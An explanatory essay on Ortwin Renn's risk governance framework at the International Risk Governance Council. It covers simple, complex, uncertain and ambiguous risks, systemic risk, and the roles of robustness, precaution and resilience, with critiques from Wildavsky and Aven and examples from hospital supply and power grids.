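# Ortwin Renn on resilience in the governance of uncertain and systemic risks

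## Renn, the IRGC and the idea that knowledge decides how a risk is governed

Ortwin Renn is a German sociologist of risk who led the design of a general framework for deciding how societies should handle possible harms. The framework belongs to risk governance, a field that studies how governments, companies, scientists and citizens gather information about a risk, argue over it and act on it. The framework's central idea is that the right way to govern a risk depends on what people know about it and how far they agree on what that knowledge means. In this framework, resilience is the capacity of a whole system to cope with surprises, meaning hazards that are unknown or highly uncertain.

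Renn studied economics, sociology and social psychology, earned a doctorate in social psychology at Cologne, and held a chair in environment and technology assessment at the University of Stuttgart until retirement. From 2016 to 2022 he was scientific director of the Institute for Advanced Sustainability Studies in Potsdam, now the Research Institute for Sustainability (RIFS). RIFS's profile page, *Prof. Dr. Dr. h.c. Ortwin Renn*, credits Renn with more than 250 scientific articles and describes the 2008 book *Risk Governance* as especially important. Renn also co-directs Dialogik, a non-profit institute that studies and organizes public participation.

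The International Risk Governance Council (IRGC) produced the framework. Morgan, Florin and colleagues (2025), in *The International Risk Governance Council*, a history that Renn co-wrote, trace the council to informal talks among business, government and academic leaders at the Engelberg Forum in Switzerland. The group had concluded that nobody could simply "manage" or "control" many of the risks that worried them, because many parties had to cooperate to handle them. With help from the Swiss government, they set up an independent foundation in Geneva, which ran from 2003 to 2012 on money from public agencies and from firms such as the reinsurer Swiss Re and the power company EDF. In 2012 the IRGC moved to EPFL, the federal technical university in Lausanne, which paid for most of its work from then on. Other funding was hard to find because the IRGC was both an academic body and an international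 think tank, and it closed in 2023.

The IRGC had no regulatory power. It brought people together and published reports on subjects from bioenergy to space debris. According to Morgan and colleagues, much of that work rested on the framework Renn's team had produced, which the IRGC published as a white paper in 2005 and followed with a shorter, revised introduction in 2017. Both versions start with framing the problem and looking for early warnings. Scientists then assess the physical harm, while social scientists study what different groups fear or hope for. The next step is to judge whether the risk is acceptable, and the one after that is to take measures to deal with it.

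### Risk agents and the systems they strike

Renn (2008), in *White Paper on Risk Governance*, a reprint of the 2005 text, defines a risk as an uncertain consequence of an event or activity for something that humans value. The IRGC's revised introduction (2017) defines risk as the severity of the consequences and the uncertainty about them, which may concern what kind of consequence will follow, how likely and how bad it is, and when and where it will occur. A harm that nobody can yet describe or assign a probability to therefore still counts as a risk, which matters for what Renn says about surprise. Both definitions also cover welcome consequences, though the IRGC concentrated on the unwelcome ones.

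Renn uses "hazard" to mean a potential for harm. Whether a hazard causes harm depends on what is exposed to it, so he separates the risk agent, which is the source of the potential harm, from the risk-absorbing system, which is what could be harmed. For influenza, the virus is the risk agent and the human body is the risk-absorbing system. Quarantine keeps the two apart, while vaccination makes the body more resistant to the virus.

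Distinguishing the agent from the system it threatens offers a second way to improve safety, because people may know a good deal about the system even when they know very little about the agent. A hospital's managers cannot list every event that might cut off its electricity, but they can find out how long its wards could keep running without power.

### Four classes of risk problem

Renn sorts risk problems into four classes: simple, complex, uncertain and ambiguous. The last three are named after difficulties that assessors face, and a simple problem is one where none of these difficulties is serious. Renn insists that the difficulties lie in the available knowledge, not in the hazards themselves. His argument starts from the claim that risks are mental constructs. Anyone can observe a death or a collapsed building, but a risk is an expectation about harm that has not happened yet, and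 it is only as good as the knowledge behind it. It is also hard to check, because proving that an assessor gave a rare event the correct probability would, in theory, require waiting forever.

Car accidents are Renn's standard example of a simple risk. The check is easy for them because they are frequent and their causes are plain. Statistics supply the data, the law sets the goals, and hardly anyone disputes that fewer crashes would be better. Renn explicitly warns against equating simple risks with negligible ones, and he puts regularly recurring natural disasters in the same class. In later work he calls simple risks "linear", a term less likely to be misread that way. Regulators can manage a simple risk with routine methods, however many deaths are at stake.

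A risk is complex when assessors struggle to identify and measure the links between many possible causes and an effect. Causes may reinforce or cancel one another, effects may take years to appear, and individuals may differ in their susceptibility. In *Inclusive Resilience*, Renn (2018) gives the example of oil platforms. An accident on a platform can begin in many ways because so many devices interact, but with enough expert work, engineers can model most of the pathways to a major accident well in advance.

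Uncertainty remains when such work cannot establish precisely how likely a harm is or what it would be. Renn's examples are earthquakes, terrorism, the health effects of pollutants at doses too low to show up in statistics, and the long-term effects of releasing genetically modified species into nature. He traces uncertainty to five sources: differences in how vulnerable targets are, errors in models, randomness, whatever lies outside a model's boundaries, and ignorance. He holds that research can reduce the first two, which he calls "epistemic", but not the other three, which he calls "aleatory".

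Classing ignorance as aleatory is odd, because analysts usually keep that term for chance, as in the roll of a die, and treat ignorance as something research can reduce. A regulator who thinks ignorance is permanent has reason to prepare for surprises at once, whereas one who thinks it is temporary may prefer to commission studies and wait. Renn's scheme favours the first approach, partly through its choice of labels. A more defensible claim is that some ignorance will remain when a decision has to be made.

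Renn uses "ambiguity", the last of the difficulties, to mean legitimate disagreement about what the evidence means or whether a risk is acceptable. He calls the first kind interpretative ambiguity. For example, scientists might agree that electromagnetic radiation intensifies the activity of neurons in the brain but disagree about whether this is an injury or an ordinary bodily response. The second kind, normative ambiguity, concerns values. The statistics on bicycle helmets are fairly clear, but some countries press cyclists to wear them and others leave the choice to the rider.

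Genetically modified crops are Renn's main example of an ambiguous risk. In the surveys Renn cites, people associated high risks with gene technology largely for social and moral reasons. They doubted that Western countries with plenty of food needed such crops, and they worried about losing control over what they ate, industrial farming, and tampering with nature. Another toxicology trial would not resolve these concerns, because the dispute is partly about what kind of agriculture people want.

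The four classes overlap. The white paper lists genetically modified organisms under both uncertainty and ambiguity, and the IRGC concedes that most risks combine several of the difficulties and that their character can shift over time. The claim that the classes describe knowledge also fits some of them better than others. People still disagree about bicycle helmets, for example, even though the knowledge is about as good as it gets. The scheme therefore classifies risks by agreement about values as well as by knowledge. It does not classify them by the size of the harm, and Renn is consistent on that point. The classification matters because each class calls for its own management strategy and its own set of participants.

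### Systemic risk

The four classes don't cover how far damage can spread, so Renn and the IRGC also use the idea of systemic risk. The term comes from economics, where it refers to a shock that causes a chain of banks or markets to fail. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, gave it a wider meaning. Its *Emerging Risks in the 21st Century* (2003) defines a systemic risk as "one that affects the systems on which society depends", and names health, transport, the environment and telecommunications as examples of such systems. A car accident, by contrast, may be a catastrophe for a family but has only an isolated impact on society.

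This definition covers what is harmed but not how the harm reaches it. Read literally, it might include a storm that closes one railway line for a day. In *Governance of Systemic Risks for Disaster Prevention and Mitigation*, Schweizer and Renn call a risk systemic when a hazard can damage some parts of a system and, through the connections between the parts, make the whole system fail. They describe several properties that distinguish such risks from others.

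Most basically, the systems depend on one another. Hospitals need electricity, and power stations need fuel. Where systems are tightly coupled and have little back-up, trouble in one soon spreads to others. Interdependence also weakens the incentive to prevent such trouble. An airline can pay for careful security and still suffer from lax checks at another carrier or airport. As Renn points out, the more other companies neglect security, the less reason each has to invest in it. Yet they would all be better off if they all invested.

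The effects of systemic risks cross borders and sectors. The blackout of August 2003 began with an event in Ohio, but its worst consequences came hundreds of miles away, in parts of the north-eastern United States and Canada. Harm that starts in one industry can also spread to public finances or politics. No single ministry or country sees all of these effects, so Schweizer and Renn call for cooperation between levels of government and between states.

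The effect of a trigger depends largely on chance. The same event may pass unnoticed on one occasion and cause a collapse on another, depending on the surrounding conditions. Past records are therefore a poor guide, so researchers use scenarios instead. Warnings are also hard to deliver, since an identical trigger may have done no harm the last time. Schweizer and Renn write that deterministic relations between cause and effect do not exist in systemic risks. Taken literally, this is too strong, because each step in a chain of events may follow ordinary physics even though no one can predict whether all the steps will occur.

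Systemic risks also involve tipping points, thresholds beyond which a system changes drastically and fast. A system may stay stable indefinitely before it reaches one, and scientists struggle to locate the threshold beforehand, so a long quiet period is weak evidence of safety. Schweizer and Renn add that governments and the public tend to underestimate systemic risks, or to recognise them and do little. Their example is climate change, which gets a great deal of attention but still lacks a coherent policy. Several crises may also strike together and make one another worse, a situation writers on the subject call a "polycrisis".

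The 2011 Fukushima nuclear disaster shows how the damage spreads. An earthquake off the coast of Japan set off a tsunami that flooded the Fukushima Daiichi power plant, where the emergency generator stood close to the sea barriers. The water knocked out the equipment that should have kept the plant supplied with electricity. Without power, the operators could not cool the reactors, which released radioactivity with consequences far beyond the site.

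Schweizer and Renn stress that most natural hazards, taken alone, are not systemic. Their damage is local and roughly proportional to the energy released, and people know the danger from experience. The risk at Fukushima became systemic because a familiar hazard combined with a vulnerable plant and human error. They also argue that a stress test that went beyond the accidents the plant's designers had planned for could have exposed the badly placed generator. An earthquake of that size was rare but not unimaginable, and if they are right about the stress test, Fukushima is good evidence of how failures cascade but weaker evidence that some hazards cannot be foreseen.

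How systemic risks fit into the four classes is not fully settled. The IRGC uses large electricity grids and the internet as examples of complex risks, and holds that research and expert technical work can normally handle complexity. Schweizer and Renn hold that established scientific methods cannot accurately estimate the probability or extent of damage from systemic risks. A continental power grid fits both descriptions. If engineers class it as uncertain rather than complex, they must prepare for failures nobody has anticipated as well as those they have modelled.

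## Robustness, precaution and resilience: what each means and when each applies

For simple risks, Renn recommends routine tools such as technical standards, labels and risk-benefit comparisons. For ambiguous risks, he recommends organized public debate. For complex and uncertain risks, such as the failure of a power grid, he recommends two strategies for each type, one for the risk agent and one for the risk-absorbing system.

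| | Measures on the risk agent | Measures on the risk-absorbing system |
|---|---|---|
| Complex risks | Risk-informed management: gather and test the expert evidence | Robustness: build up buffers against known threats |
| Uncertain risks | Precaution: contain the agent and move in small, reversible steps | Resilience: improve the ability to cope with surprises |

### Complex risks: better evidence and robustness

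Knowledge about a complex risk usually exists, but it is scattered among experts who disagree about it. Renn wants assessors to collect all the serious claims and test them against one another. They can pool existing studies in a meta-analysis or run a Delphi survey, in which experts answer separately, see the group's answers and then revise their own. They need not arrive at a single answer. If they find wide margins of uncertainty, Renn tells risk managers to use the measures for uncertain risks. Otherwise, managers can weigh costs and benefits much as they would for a simple risk.

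Robustness, the capacity to withstand threats known in advance, is the strategy that matches the risk-absorbing system. One instrument is the safety factor, a margin that allows for differences between individuals. Renn puts the usual factor at 10 to 100 for exposure at work and 100 to 1,000 for exposure of the public. If tests suggested that 50 milligrams of a chemical a day did no harm, a factor of 100 would set the daily limit at half a milligram. The public gets the larger margin because it includes infants and sick people, who may be far more sensitive than the average worker.

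Renn's other instruments of robustness include redundant and diverse safety devices, building codes, zoning laws that keep houses away from natural hazards, and iodine tablets, which fill the thyroid gland with harmless iodine so that it takes up less of the radioactive kind. Organizations can also train themselves to run dangerous operations with very few accidents. Each of these measures is designed for an identified threat. Iodine tablets, for example, do not protect against radioactive caesium.

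### Uncertain risks: precaution and resilience

When uncertainty is high, Renn judges a risk agent by features that are easier to establish than a safe dose or a failure rate, such as how long it persists, how widely it spreads and whether its effects are reversible. A chemical that lingers in rivers for decades deserves more caution than one that breaks down within hours, even if toxicologists know equally little about how either affects people.

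For Renn, precaution means limiting a poorly understood risk agent so that errors stay small and decisions can be reversed. He calls this "learning by restricted errors". A company might release a new product in one place, watch it closely and stop if harm appears. Regulators can also require the best available control technology, or insist that exposure stay as low as reasonably achievable. Under a closely related standard in some countries' case law, firms must reduce a risk unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. Precaution mainly aims to avoid irreversible harm and does not amount to a general ban on new things.

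Resilience, the capacity to cope with surprises, is the matching strategy for the risk-absorbing system. Renn's instruments for it are strengthening the immune system, having several means to the same end, keeping flexible responses available, and improving emergency management and the system's ability to adapt. He also includes reducing vulnerability "even in the absence of a concrete threat", which is the clearest statement of how resilience differs from robustness.

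The white paper's glossary also distinguishes the two by scope: robustness concerns how well parts of a system resist small changes within a well-defined range, while resilience concerns the whole system. This distinction doesn't always match the one between known and unknown threats. A sea wall, for example, may protect an entire town, but only against a threat its engineers anticipated. Whether the threat is known matters more in practice, because it determines which strategy a manager should choose.

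### The argument for resilience

Renn does not set out the case for resilience as a formal argument, but it is easy to reconstruct:

1. Measures aimed at a particular cause of harm work only if someone knows the cause.
2. Some causes will stay unknown until it is too late for such measures.
3. People can strengthen a system without knowing what will strike it.
4. Therefore some of the effort spent on safety should go into strengthening systems.

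Linkov, Florin and Trump, in *An Introduction to 2nd Volume of the Resource Guide on Resilience*, support the first two steps. They write that risk assessment works well for clearly defined threats to well-understood targets, but that in highly interconnected systems analysts lack the data to complete an assessment and the expertise to identify every threat. The first premise is a little too strong, since partial knowledge often suffices. Port cities, for example, quarantined ships centuries before anyone had identified a bacterium. The second premise is hard to prove from past disasters, because hindsight makes most of them look foreseeable. But it requires only that people will miss some causes, which is very likely.

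The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Aven and Thekdi (2018), in *The Importance of Resilience-Based Strategies in Risk Analysis, and Vice Versa*, defend it with the example of redundancy: a manager can add a back-up without knowing which events might make it necessary or how likely they are. This is possible because many causes lead to the same few effects, so a hospital can prepare for a power cut whatever its cause. Linkov and colleagues therefore advise analysts to start from a system's critical functions and ask what happens when one of them fails. But somebody still has to guess which functions might fail, since back-up batteries don't help if the water is contaminated.

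The conclusion is limited to "some" effort because the premises don't settle how much. Linkov and colleagues point out that preparing every mile of coastline for a Category 5 hurricane would be ruinously expensive. Planners therefore have to pick the functions whose loss would do the most harm, which is already a judgement about risk. The premises also give no reason to neglect threats that people understand. The IRGC holds that resilience is needed where impacts are very uncertain and a catastrophe is possible, and that it must rest on sound risk assessment. In *Resilience in IRGC's Recommendations for Risk Governance (Risk Governance Framework)*, a 2016 summary of the council's position, Florin likewise warns against neglecting conventional risk management. Florin adds that managers face a trade-off, because money spent on hardening a system can't be spent on helping it recover.

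Resilience needs precaution because a system can recover only if enough of it survives, and precaution limits how much damage an error can do. However, several contributors to the IRGC's resource guide worry about moral hazard, in which people who expect a system to recover take bigger risks with it.

### A hospital's drug supply

A hypothetical hospital uses 100 doses of a drug a day. Deliveries are sometimes late, but the pharmacist knows from the records that a delay almost never lasts two weeks. The hospital therefore holds 1,500 doses, enough for 15 days. This is an example of robustness because the pharmacist has matched the buffer to a known threat.

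Now suppose that a second treatment works for 60% of the patients. In a stoppage, only the other 40% need the drug, so the hospital uses 40 doses a day and the stock lasts 1,500 ÷ 40 = 37.5 days. The second treatment is a resilience measure because it helps whether the cause is a factory fire, an export ban or something nobody has thought of. The hospital could also reach 37.5 days by storing 3,750 doses, but if the manufacturer found that every batch was contaminated, the bigger stock would be worthless, while the second treatment would still serve 60% of patients.

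Precautionary measures are possible only when there is a risk agent to act on. Suppose the hospital wants to switch to a cheaper supplier whose new production process has no track record. The hospital could at first buy only 10 doses a day from it and keep the old contract for the other 90. If the new supplier failed, the shortfall would be 10 doses a day, which the stock could cover for 150 days, and the hospital could return to the old arrangement.

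Each measure covers a gap left by the others. They also depend on ordinary assessment. Doctors have to establish the 60% figure, and the pharmacist has to check that the two treatments don't share an ingredient or a factory. If they do, one event could make both unavailable.

### Where the boundary blurs

The hospital's stock would also help in a short, unforeseen stoppage, so a robustness measure can provide some resilience at no extra cost. Renn's lists also overlap, with redundancy and diversity in safety devices under robustness and diversity of means under resilience. The white paper's summary of strategies lists "coping capacity" as an instrument of robustness, but the glossary entry for the term points to resilience, and Florin uses it to explain resilience. Sellke and Renn's (2019) lecture slides, *Governing and communicating risks in a post-truth era*, put redundancy under resilience.

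The same slides apply the strategies to flooding, with levees as an example of robustness and floating houses and canals that let water into a city as examples of resilience. A levee fails when the water rises above the height its builders chose, whereas a floating house rises with the water. But flooding is a familiar hazard, and a floating house is no use in a drought. Its builder knows to expect floods but not how high the water will come. Renn's phrase "unknown or highly uncertain" covers both this uncertainty and the much deeper ignorance of not knowing what will happen at all.

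Redundancy and diversity differ in a similar way. A second generator beside the first covers an ordinary breakdown, but one flood can disable both. A different source of power in a different place survives more kinds of event, including some nobody has identified. The less a manager has to know about a threat to choose a measure against it, the closer that measure is to resilience. On this reading, the boundary is a matter of degree, and the white paper's lists are more useful for finding options than for classifying them.

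Other fields define robustness and resilience differently, as Renn acknowledges in a footnote. Most writers on natural hazards treat robustness as a component of resilience. In much of cybernetics, the study of control and feedback, robustness means that small changes hardly affect a numerical result, and resilience means that surprises hardly affect the whole system. Renn says his own usage is close to this one. Florin notes that in research on decision-making, a robust choice is one that performs well enough across many possible futures, which seems closer to Renn's resilience than to his robustness. *Resilience of Urban Technical Networks* reports that a resilient system is supposed to be robust, redundant and diversified. One ministry may therefore take a policy that promises "resilience" to mean higher sea walls, while another takes it to mean better evacuation plans.

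### Wildavsky's preference for resilience

The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky gave resilience a much larger role than Renn does. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), he accepted that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, but argued that learning from errors and recovering from them usually works better. In the book's chapter *Anticipation versus Resilience*, he described the alternative, anticipation, as control by "a central mind" that tries to predict and prevent dangers before they do damage.

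Anticipation is better than resilience only if people know what will happen, when, how and how much, and then act on that knowledge. In *Risk and Safety*, Wildavsky and Wildavsky say that resilience needs far less foresight but far more general resources, such as wealth, knowledge and the capacity to organize. They quote an estimate that a 15% rise in income reduces the risks of a 45-year-old factory worker about as much as removing every hazard from the workplace. Safety rules that slow growth may therefore lead to more deaths. However, the estimate may overstate the benefit of higher income, because illness also lowers people's incomes.

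Wildavsky still saw a need for anticipation. In *Trial Without Error* (1979), written days after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, he conceded that relying on resilience alone would overload people's ability to respond. He proposed guarding against the most likely or most dangerous failures and using a variety of energy sources to deal with the rest, an idea close to Renn's "diversity of means". He would have limited nuclear power if it had looked likely to dominate the industry.

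Wildavsky went further in the later book. In a review of it, *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, Short (1990) notes that Wildavsky prefers resilience unless people can both predict a change well and know what to do about it. His "rule of sacrifice" is that a whole stays stable only if its parts take risks and some of them fail. Short objects that this ignores fairness, because vague benefits to society are unlikely to reassure people who suffer from somebody else's errors. Wildavsky also inferred from rising safety that the benefits of new technologies must outweigh their dangers. Short replies that some of the improvement came from anticipation, because governments monitored public health and acted early.

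Wildavsky and Renn agree that poor knowledge strengthens the case for resilience. They disagree most clearly about precaution. Wildavsky and Wildavsky complain that the precautionary principle lets regulators ignore the harm their own rules may do. This objection is good against a blanket ban but weaker against Renn's small, reversible steps. In a passage Short quotes, Wildavsky himself wanted society to sample the unknown "in small doses".

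Renn and Wildavsky disagree about larger errors. Renn reserves trial and error for simple risks with low impact, and Sellke and Renn list its inadequacy among the problems of systemic risk. People can learn from a mistake only if its effects stay local and leave time for another attempt. When failures spread, the part of a system that takes a risk can bring down the whole system. Wildavsky's own account of redundancy supports this point, since redundancy works only if the back-ups fail independently. Renn's argument is stronger, at least for systemic risks.

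### Aven's objection

Terje Aven, a risk scientist at the University of Stavanger in Norway, worries about the opposite mistake, replacing risk analysis with resilience. Many organizations and leaders, including the former UN secretary-general Ban Ki-moon, have called for a shift "from risk to resilience". In *The Call for a Shift from Risk to Resilience*, Aven (2019) argues that this call makes sense only as a plea to give resilience more weight, because people still need risk analysis to gain knowledge, balance different concerns and decide how to spend limited money.

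Aven and Thekdi call relying on resilience alone "an extremely poor policy", for two reasons. First, understanding causes leads to more effective measures. Training can strengthen the body against infections in general, for example, but doctors can do more once they know why a particular infection occurs. Second, resources are scarce. Suppose a system is resilient to event A1 but not to event A2, and A1 is about a million times as likely. A measure that greatly improves resilience to A2 may hardly reduce the overall risk. It might still be worth having, but nobody can judge that without some idea of how likely the events are.

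They also express the relationship in symbols. Let A stand for the events that may occur, C for their consequences and U for the uncertainty about both:

Risk = (A, C, U) = (A, U) + (C, U | A)

The plus sign means "combined with". The first term covers which events may occur, and the second covers their consequences if they do. Resilience belongs in the second term, so on this account a resilience analysis is always part of a risk analysis. That conclusion follows from how Aven and Thekdi define risk, so someone who defines it differently need not accept it. Linkov, Trump and a third author took the opposite view in the title of a 2018 piece in *Nature*, "Risk and resilience must be independently managed". The practical argument about scarce resources is stronger, because it holds under either definition.

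In a podcast from the University of Stavanger (2025), Aven suggests statements such as "not likely", together with a judgement of how strong the evidence is, rather than demanding precise probabilities. He also warns that people who dwell too much on surprises may become so cautious that "nothing good would happen".

This doesn't count against Renn, whose framework Aven and Thekdi cite as an example of the broad approach they favour, but it does show a difficulty in applying it. The term (C, U | A) covers what follows from an event A, and nobody can specify a true surprise in advance. Planners can partly avoid this problem by defining A as the loss of a function. The hospital's pharmacist can work out what would happen if the drug stopped arriving for any reason, and the answer is 15 or 37.5 days. Planners must still judge how likely such a stoppage is, and so how much to spend on preparing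 for it.

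## How much resilience is enough, and who decides

Nobody can calculate how much to spend on preparing for a failure without knowing how likely it is. Renn therefore proposes that the people who would benefit from a risk and the people who would suffer from it negotiate the level of protection. He set this out in *Inclusive Resilience*, which the IRGC included in its 2016 resource guide. The paper also gives resilience a much wider meaning than the white paper did.

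### A wider meaning

The white paper treated resilience as one of four strategies for complex and uncertain risks. In 2016 Renn adopted a distinction by Daniel Lorenz, a German disaster researcher, between adaptive, coping and participative aspects of resilience. Renn matched each aspect to one of the three difficulties, a management style and a set of participants.

| Risk problem | Aspect of resilience | Management style | Who deliberates |
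|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | None | Routine | Agency staff |
| Complex | Adaptive | Risk-informed | Experts and risk managers |
| Uncertain | Coping | Precaution-based | Officials, scientists and affected stakeholders |
| Ambiguous | Participative | Discourse-based | All of these and the wider public |

Risk-informed management and precaution used to be separate strategies that acted on the risk agent. Each now corresponds to an aspect of resilience, as does public debate about ambiguous risks. Robustness has since been included too. Liu and Renn's research review, *Polycrisis and Systemic Risk* (2025), puts it under "bounce-back" resilience, which means resisting a shock and returning to the original state as fast as possible. In a chapter of *Towards Energy System Resilience* (2026), Renn notes that even avoiding irreversible harm, the main aim of precaution, is now often called a resilience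 strategy. The term now covers almost every approach to risk except the routine management of simple risks.

The wider meaning of resilience is useful because a city needs more than back-up generators and spare parts to get through a crisis. Officials also have to learn from what is happening, and residents have to accept decisions about who goes without. A rationing plan that people consider unfair may fail even if the engineering is excellent.

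Under the broader definition, managers can no longer tell from the word "resilience" what to do. Renn writes that the main challenge with oil platforms is deciding how much to invest in "resilience". By the 2005 definitions that would mostly be robustness, because engineers know the main threats. An operator could respond by building thicker blast walls against known explosions or by training the crew to improvise in unknown ones. The claim that resilience protects people also becomes nearly empty if expert assessment, precaution and public debate all count as resilience. The narrower definition is better for choosing between measures.

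A broad idea of resilience is also harder to measure. Gössling-Reisemann (2016), in *Resilience Preparing Energy Systems for the Unexpected*, points out that a strict analysis of resilience to any stressor would have to include unknown ones, which is impossible. Gössling-Reisemann still values the broad idea as a guide for designers, and thinks its vagueness helps sociologists and engineers work together. Wigger, Pragada and colleagues, in *Indicators for the Resilience Monitoring of Energy Systems*, conclude that no universal set of indicators seems to work, so each system needs its own. A government therefore can't apply one resilience target to hospitals, railways and banks, but it can still measure narrower things, such as how many hours a hospital can run without outside power.

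### Confidence and actual ability

Since nobody can measure resilience to surprises directly, people often rely on how prepared they feel. Renn separates objective resilience, the actual ability of a system to withstand stress, from subjective resilience, the confidence of those in charge that they can master a crisis. For known risks, people can learn from experience whether that confidence was justified, and Renn expects subjective and objective resilience to converge over long periods. For extremely rare events, people have only models and expectations, which differ widely between groups, especially between those who would benefit from a risk and those who would bear it.

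Suppose an emergency plan works only half the time. If a storm tests it every year, the chance of ten successes in a row is 1 in 1,024, so its managers will almost certainly discover the problem within a decade. But if the hazard has a 1% chance of striking in any year, there is a 74% chance that it will not strike during a 30-year career, and the managers could retire still confident in a plan that was never tested.

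Renn nevertheless writes that uncertain and ambiguous problems call for a concept of resilience "operationalized as confidence in one's coping capacity". This is risky because experience has tested that confidence least on such problems. A company that wants permission for a new plant also has a motive to sound confident. Renn's point is more defensible as a description of negotiations, since people decide what to accept partly by how well they think they could cope. He concedes that the boundary between the two kinds of resilience is "fuzzy" when the effects of a risk are uncertain.

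Stress tests can supply some of the missing experience. Liu and Renn recommend testing a system against a variety of "black swans", unlikely events that would do enormous damage. Any particular one will probably never happen, but there are many of them. If 100 independent threats each had a 1% chance of occurring in a decade, the chance of at least one would be 63%. Liu and Renn argue that if a system copes with many different scenarios, its managers can be fairly confident that it will survive whichever event does occur.

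That inference holds only if the scenarios differ in what they disable. If ten tests all assume that the telephones work, they give no information about a crisis in which the telephones fail. Reverse stress testing partly solves this problem. Testers begin with a known weakness, such as dependence on one telephone network, and then look for events that could turn it into a failure. In the biomimetic approach, which Liu and Renn also describe, designers would make many random variants of a digital copy of the system, expose them all to shocks and use the best performer as a blueprint. This removes some of the designers' bias, but somebody still has to choose the shocks.

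### Four forms of deliberation

Agency staff can handle simple risks largely on their own. They consult outsiders mainly when those outsiders know how to make a measure cheaper or more effective. They also keep monitoring the risk in case it is less simple than it looked.

For complex risks, Renn wants social scientists to join the experts who test the evidence, so that public controversies come as less of a surprise. If the experts find ambiguity, they cannot settle the matter alone.

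For uncertain risks, officials and scientists meet the directly affected groups at round tables, in mediation or in negotiations over the wording of a rule. They mainly discuss how much uncertainty and ignorance they will accept in exchange for a potential benefit. Renn hopes they can agree on an extra margin of safety that the potential victims find tolerable and the beneficiaries are willing to pay for. Precaution can protect people from a catastrophe, but too much of it can stop a useful innovation. The parties also discuss how they would cope if the worst happened and who would compensate whom.

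When a risk is ambiguous, the wider public takes part in the decision through citizens' juries, consensus conferences and similar procedures, including people the risk affects only indirectly. Participants first ask whether their disagreement is about risk at all. Renn's example is "designer babies". Some critics fear the consequences of altering human genes, but others reject the goal of improving people's performance, so no safety margin would satisfy them.

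Elected politicians could object that weighing such trade-offs is their job. Liu and Renn give two reasons for involving residents and stakeholders too. They often know things about local conditions that experts don't, and neither science nor the law alone can determine how to weigh one value against another. The second reason shows that somebody must make a value judgement, but not that stakeholders should make it, so it is a better argument for consulting them than for giving them the final say.

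Deliberation also takes time, which is scarce in an emergency, so people have to agree on priorities before the crisis, when few are interested in them. Liu and Renn acknowledge that citizens face information overload, that authorities dislike sharing power and that prolonged disputes can end in political paralysis. Governments may also choose popular measures that do little. Liu and Renn suggest that climate education may win more public support than regulation or economic incentives while doing less to cut fossil fuel use.

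Stakeholder negotiations are particularly open to capture. An energy company can pay staff to attend meetings for a year, while a patient who depends on an electric breathing machine probably can't attend at all. For ordinary citizens, Liu and Renn favour randomly selected assemblies, so that everyone has an equal chance of taking part. Random selection prevents the best-organised groups from filling the seats, but whoever chooses the question and the expert witnesses still has much influence.

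Leaving everything to technicians is also risky. According to the science news service idw, the idea of resilience can lead to "technocratic solutionism", an over-reliance on technical fixes for complex social and ecological problems. The warning accompanied research by Benjamin Hofbauer, Pia-Johanna Schweizer and others on the ethics of climate adaptation in Germany's Erft river basin.

### Disputes over how to classify a risk

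People have a reason to fight over how a risk is classified, because the class determines who takes part in the debate. A manufacturer may insist that its product poses a complex risk, which would leave the debate to experts, while its opponents may call the risk ambiguous, which would bring in the public.

The white paper proposes that stakeholders help classify the risk before the assessment begins. Key stakeholders, such as industry, campaign groups and other public agencies, would join assessors and risk managers on a screening board. The board would also choose the assessment methods and decide who takes part in later steps, and officials could reclassify the risk as they learned more. If the parties still cannot agree, the white paper suggests that the only achievable compromise may be a worst-case analysis of monitoring, covering how soon anyone would detect harm, how good the surveillance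 is and whether the source could be removed.

The fallback is sensible because people can answer those questions without agreeing on the class. It also favours caution, since a product whose harm would stay hidden for years does badly on those questions however its makers classify it. The screening board is less convincing, because someone has to appoint it and ordinary citizens have no seat on it. It could decide that a risk is not ambiguous, and thus exclude the public, without hearing from them.

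### When one crisis feeds another

Renn's recent work on connected systems makes it harder to settle how much resilience is enough and who should decide. People have too little experience of rare events, and where there are tipping points, the experience they do have can mislead them. A lake may absorb fertiliser for years with no visible damage and then quickly fill with algae. By then, Liu and Renn warn, it may be too late to change course. In a June 2025 lecture, *Gefühlte Angst oder echte Bedrohung* ("Felt fear or real threat"), Renn said that trial and error is not a suitable way to deal with tipping points.

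Governments therefore have to act before the damage is visible, which is difficult when the measures are expensive or unpopular. Recovery may be impossible beyond the threshold, which is another reason resilience needs precaution.

Renn also told his audience in June 2025 that successfully coping with one crisis can make another worse. Liu and Renn give the example of replacing a fossil-fuel power station with a solar plant, which reduces climate risks but may increase the risk of blackouts when the sun isn't shining. Similarly, strict building rules in flood-prone areas can make housing unaffordable and push people into poverty. Dividing responsibility among separate agencies encourages such outcomes, because a flood authority gets credit for protecting houses from flooding but isn't blamed if its rules raise rents.

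In *New Challenges for Risk Governance*, Renn (2025) concludes that the traditional approach to risk will not suffice for a polycrisis. These two examples do not show that governments can do without that approach. Nightfall is predictable, and economists can estimate how a building rule affects rents, so ordinary analysis could find both problems if somebody asked the analysts to look beyond their own sector.

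Malware is a harder case. Liu and Renn describe how it circulates until it breaches one target's defences, then turns that target into a weapon against others. The risk-absorbing system has become a risk agent, which undermines the 2005 table's neat division between the two. The owner of a computer network might accept a weak defence if only the owner's data were at stake, but the owners of connected networks also have an interest in how strong that defence is. A level of resilience that is enough for one system may be far too little for the systems connected to it.

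If everything is connected, an assessment could go on forever. Liu and Renn say that how to draw a system's boundaries is still an unanswered question. They advise analysts to focus on the agents most able to cause harm and on how those agents interact.

### A power cut

These problems all arise in electricity supply. ESYS (2021), a project of the German science academies on future energy systems, expects the energy transition and digitalisation to create new risks to the supply, and calls for a resilience strategy that will "reliably prevent blackouts". Renn (2026) sets a more modest goal in *Resilienz in Zeiten von Polykrisen* ("Resilience in times of polycrisis"), a talk on 9 February for an event about power cuts. He defines resilience as a system's ability to maintain its basic functions under high and unforeseen stress, or to restore them quickly. Under this definition, a system can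 have a blackout and still be resilient if the essential services keep running or soon return.

Renn divides resilience into technical, organisational and social components. The technical measures are physical protection (such as firewalls and video surveillance), diversity, redundancy and buffers, which give people time to respond. In a chapter of *Towards Energy System Resilience*, Derendorf and colleagues provide evidence for one technical measure: devices on a local grid that switch to a fallback setting when the communications network fails. For example, a device may hold its last power level or respond to the voltage it measures itself. These fallbacks do not require knowing why the network failed, and they helped keep voltages and the loads on lines and transformers within safe limits.

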